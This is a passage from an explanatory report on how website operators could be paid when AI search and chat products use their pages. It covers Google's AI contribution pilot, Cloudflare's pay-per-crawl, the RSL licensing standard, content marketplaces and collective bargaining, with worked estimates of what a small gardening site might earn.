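The last answer is based on what Roxanne Carter told the House of Lords committee about Google's deal with Bloomsbury. The gardener's site is neither a news publication nor a private archive, so only the AI contribution pilot could pay its owner.

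### Payment for contributing to an answer

The AI contribution pilot appears inside Search Console. Once Google admits an operator, the operator accepts the terms, enters bank details and then sees monthly earnings. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that the pilot covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app, and has spread well beyond news publishers.

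Google pays only when a page "contributes significantly" to creating an answer. The page has to influence the answer while the model is generating it, according to the help document quoted in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026). Google pays nothing if it only links to the page or uses it afterwards to confirm a fact. The gardener's page could therefore appear as a source under an answer about pruning and earn nothing.

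That rule makes sense because a link can appear beside an answer that uses little of the linked page. But the operator can't check Google's decision, because Google doesn't show which answers earned money, how it judged the page's contribution or how much it paid for each answer. Participants told The Information that their earnings rise and fall from month to month without explanation.

The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reports the number of participants and what some of them earn. One early participant makes more than $1 million a year, and another received $50,000 to $60,000 within a few months of joining. Smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months, according to the passage quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*.

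The widely repeated figure of 0.1% of advertising revenue applies only to several small and midsize sites, whose payments came to less than that. At that rate, a site with $200,000 a year in advertising revenue would receive under $200. If AI answers had cost it even 5% of that revenue, or $10,000, the payment would replace less than 2% of the loss.

Sites covering subjects with a keen audience and few competing sites, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*. This could be because Google pays less for pages it can easily replace, or because people ask AI products a lot of questions about games.

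An executive at one participating publisher said that in the pilot, Google uses the content and then decides for itself what it is worth. Operators can cancel at any time, but this appears to end only the payments. They still have to use the separate opt-out to remove their sites from AI answers. An operator who leaves the pilot in protest at a low payment therefore saves Google money without denying it the content.

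The pilot may still help publishers, because Google now has a working system for assigning money to individual sites. That weakens Google's argument that paying millions of sites would be too complex, at least for grounding. Google confirmed to Davies and Guaglione that the pilot was an early test of how best to reward high-quality content. Critics quoted in the same article suspect the pilot is really a "legal fig leaf", because Google could cite the payments in court or to a regulator.

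### Charging a crawler for each page

Pay-per-crawl gives the operator the first move on price. Cloudflare introduced its version in July 2025 as a private test. It uses the web's ordinary system of requests and numbered replies, including "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone had used:

1. An AI crawler asks for the gardener's pruning page and attaches a digital signature that proves which company runs it.
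2. Cloudflare, which stands in front of the gardener's server, checks the gardener's settings. If they say to charge this crawler, it replies with code 402 and a price.
3. The crawler's software compares the price with its budget. If the company accepts, the crawler asks again and states that it will pay.
4. Cloudflare sends the page with a record of the charge, later collects the money from the AI company and passes it on to the gardener.

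A crawler can save a step by stating in its first request the most it will pay. Without the signature, a dishonest crawler could run up charges in another company's name.

The operator can let one crawler in free, charge a second and block a third. When Cloudflare launched the test, each site had a single price for all its pages, so a newspaper had to charge as much for its weather page as for an investigation. If a crawler's owner had no payment account, the request for money effectively blocked the crawler.

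Charging by the page works poorly for training, because a developer that pays for a page once can keep the copy and train several models on it. Operators could limit reuse in their terms, but they would have to find out whether the developer had complied.

### What one page might earn

Google's price for search grounding gives a rough idea of what retrieval is worth. In 2025, Google charged developers $35 per 1,000 prompts grounded in Google Search, or 3.5 cents a prompt, beyond a free allowance. If Google passed half of that to the sites whose pages it retrieved, and each answer used seven pages, the sites would earn 0.25 cents per page.

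At that rate, a gardener whose pages the system retrieved 2,000 times a month would get $5 a month, and a newspaper with 20 million monthly retrievals would get $50,000. Google's advertising service AdSense generally holds back earnings until they reach $100 in the US. With the same threshold, the gardener would wait 20 months for the first payment.

These amounts are small for each page, but they could cover the average loss of advertising. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, an AI Overview reduced clicks by 0.23 per search. If each lost click is one page view, websites lose 0.2 to 0.7 cents of advertising income each time an overview appears, based on Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate of $9 to $31 per thousand page views. Half of Google's grounding price would be 1.75 cents, which is more than that loss.

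Google is unlikely to pay that much on its own search pages. It earned about $198 billion from more than 5 trillion searches in 2024, or about 4 cents a search. A payment of 1.75 cents would take over 40% of that. Covering only the sites' lost advertising revenue would take between 5% and 18%, though these shares would be higher if searches that produce an overview earn less than average, as they may. So a price could probably compensate sites as a group and leave Google with most of its revenue, but Google might not accept it voluntarily.

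The calculation leaves out lost subscriptions, which matter more than adverts to many newspapers.

### Really Simple Licensing

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard format for stating licence terms. A group of publishers and technology companies launched it in September 2025, and its backers include Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and People Inc. An operator adds a line to robots.txt that points to a machine-readable licence file. The file can allow search but not training, for example, or require a fee per crawl, a subscription, or a payment each time an AI system uses a page to produce an answer. It can also allow free use in return for credit.

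A payment per answer solves one weakness of pay-per-crawl, because a developer would owe another payment each time it reused a stored copy. But the operator's server records only the fetch. The reuse happens inside the developer's systems, so the operator would depend on the developer to report honestly how often it used the page.

The licence file, like robots.txt, doesn't block crawlers by itself. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, three large networks that deliver web pages, backed the RSL standard when it reached version 1.0 in December 2025. Their support gave operators a way to turn away crawlers that hadn't agreed to terms. More than 1,500 organisations supported the standard by then. No major AI developer had committed to paying under RSL when it launched.

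### Marketplaces for content

TollBit runs a marketplace that works much like pay-per-crawl. It sends AI bots to a separate entrance to a publisher's site, where they can pay the publisher's price for a page, and it makes its money by charging the AI companies a fee. It already monitors bots for thousands of publishers, which are potential sellers, but the buyers it had announced in 2025 didn't include the largest AI developers.

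Microsoft opened its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026, after developing it with publishers including the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Hearst, People Inc. and Vox Media. Publishers set the terms for using their content to ground AI answers, and Microsoft reports how much buyers use it. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, was the first buyer, and Microsoft was bringing in Yahoo as another. People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, had compared the arrangement to ordering à la carte and said his company's deal with OpenAI was closer to "all-you-can-eat".

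Microsoft said the marketplace was for publishers of all sizes, though it began with large ones. It is the most promising of these systems for operators because the company running it also wants the content. This is also a risk, because Microsoft would run the marketplace, be a major customer and supply the sales figures.

Other companies share revenue. Perplexity set aside $42.5 million in August 2025 for publishers and promised them 80% of the income from a $5 monthly subscription called Comet Plus. ProRata gives half the revenue from its AI answers to the publishers whose work they draw on. Even a large share brings publishers little money if the product has few customers. If 100,000 people subscribed to Comet Plus for a year, publishers would share $4.8 million, less than a tenth of what Google reportedly pays Reddit.

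There are few public figures on how much website operators have earned from these systems, and the companies running the systems would have every reason to publish the figures if they were large.

### Selling what others can take free

An AI company will pay for a page if paying is cheaper or safer than the alternatives. According to Brooker, one publishing executive told Press Gazette that AI companies ignoring robots.txt had scraped the executive's site more than 12 million times in three months. At 0.25 cents a page, those visits would have earned the site $30,000.

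The site probably couldn't have collected that much. Some of the bots would have left rather than pay, and others would have disguised themselves. If a scraping service could supply the same page for 0.1 cents and the operator charged 0.25 cents, the extra 0.15 cents would buy a clear legal position and a reliable connection. A large company worried about lawsuits might pay extra for those, but a start-up short of money might not.

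Even a site that sells licences may go unpaid if an AI company can get its content from search results without visiting the site. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that collect web data, alleging that they had taken Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit said it had published a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that Perplexity had reproduced its contents within hours.

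Better blocking therefore raises prices only for pages that buyers can't get elsewhere. It raises them most for pages with new information, such as today's football scores, because older archives don't contain it. This market for grounding would largely survive a court ruling that training on open pages is lawful, as long as operators could still refuse to serve their pages.

### A buyer that also supplies the visitors

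None of the tools for small sites lets an operator charge Google's search crawler without risking the site's search traffic. The Search Console opt-out lets operators withhold content but not set a price for it. Google could let them set a minimum payment for grounding and skip their pages when it wasn't willing to pay that much. Operators would then learn whether Google thought their pages were worth the minimum they had set. Google's automated advertising auctions already make such decisions in a fraction of a second.

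Google's free access to websites' content also limits what its competitors can pay. If a rival paid sites 1.75 cents for each answer and produced a billion answers a month, it would spend $17.5 million a month on content that Google got for nothing or for the small sums in its pilot. The rival might pay for a while to avoid lawsuits or to get better sources, as Microsoft and Amazon have done, but it would have a strong reason to pay only the few publishers whose absence its users would notice.

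### Close substitutes

A developer can bargain down any site that others can replace, because losing that site alone matters little. Each of the previous section's three apple sites, for example, had a leave-one-out value of only 5. Automated pricing makes this worse for sellers. A person negotiating a licence might not bother to compare a hundred gardening sites, but a crawler that receives each price before buying can compare them instantly. If the gardener asks for one cent and a similar site asks for a tenth of a cent, the software will choose the cheaper page unless the gardener's is noticeably better.

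Some sites will never charge for their content. A garden centre publishes pruning advice to sell trees, a charity wants as many people as possible to read its guides, and a public university may have a duty to share its research. All may be glad to appear in an AI answer without payment. Because AI companies could use these free sources, the price of common advice would fall towards zero even if every company obeyed every licence.

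A low price for each site's content isn't necessarily a market failure, since prices are normally low when supply is abundant. But AI companies benefit from that abundance. With a hundred independent gardening sites, a model can compare their advice and reject the errors. If each site earns nothing because the other 99 exist, their owners may close them, and the price would recover only after most of the sites had gone.

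Local reporting, specialist reviews and original data have fewer substitutes. Their publishers could plausibly earn something from a per-use market if competitors can't publish a rewritten version minutes later and sell it for less.

### Who receives the money

Google's two display programmes and two pilots would pay about 8,800 publications and partners if none took part in more than one. Lawenda found more than 3.4 million working sites in just five European countries, so the number of recipients would equal about 0.26% of the number of those sites. The true share is smaller because the programmes operate in many more countries and the same newspaper can belong to several programmes.

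The payments are very unequal even among those recipients. In the AI contribution pilot, one publisher earns more than $1 million a year. If the other participants averaged $10,000 each, which may be more than many of them receive, that publisher would still get about half of the money. Large sites supply more of what people ask about, so unequal payments aren't necessarily unfair. But nobody outside Google can tell whether the best-paid site contributed a thousand times as much as the worst-paid one.

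The money also often goes to someone other than the person who did the work. A news publisher doesn't have to share its licence fee with reporters unless their contracts or local law require it. Le Monde agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its income from OpenAI, which is unusual enough that other newsrooms have cited it. Companies that host other people's pages can sell access to them, as Reddit did, and might not tell the writers.

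### Bargaining together

Small operators could pool their rights. The RSL Collective, a nonprofit launched alongside the RSL standard, offers to negotiate for any site that joins, much as music societies do for songwriters. Membership is free, and members can still make their own deals. In the UK, the Copyright Licensing Agency and two partner bodies announced in 2025 that they were developing a licence for training generative AI, particularly for publishers and authors who couldn't negotiate directly with developers.

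Pooling reduces each site's costs. A gardener whose site earned $5 a month could not pay an auditor to check an AI company's figures. Ten thousand such sites would together earn $600,000 a year, and a tenth of that would pay for a modest audit.

A collective raises prices only if it can withhold its members' content. Membership doesn't prevent separate deals, so a buyer that dislikes the collective's price can approach the most useful members individually, and they may accept. The collective would then be left with the pages that buyers want least. Stricter membership rules would stop this, but a publisher that can get $20 million a year alone has little reason to accept them.

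Competition law is another obstacle to joint bargaining, but Australia lets businesses with turnover below A$10 million bargain as a group after filing a short form. Its competition regulator also allowed Country Press Australia, which represents regional newspapers, to bargain jointly with Google and Facebook, and both companies reached deals with it. At the time, the government was threatening to force the platforms into arbitration, which gave the newspapers leverage that most websites lack.

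A hosting company may be better placed than a new association to organise small sites. A host such as Shoptet, which already refuses AI training by default, could instead charge for it by default, negotiate one price for all its customers and deduct the payments from their bills. The gardener would find it much easier to get $5 a month off a hosting bill than to collect $5 from each of several AI companies.

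The host would need its customers' permission, and the customers would have to monitor how much of the money it kept. But if several large hosts withheld their customers' pages at the same time, an AI company could no longer replace one gardening site with another.
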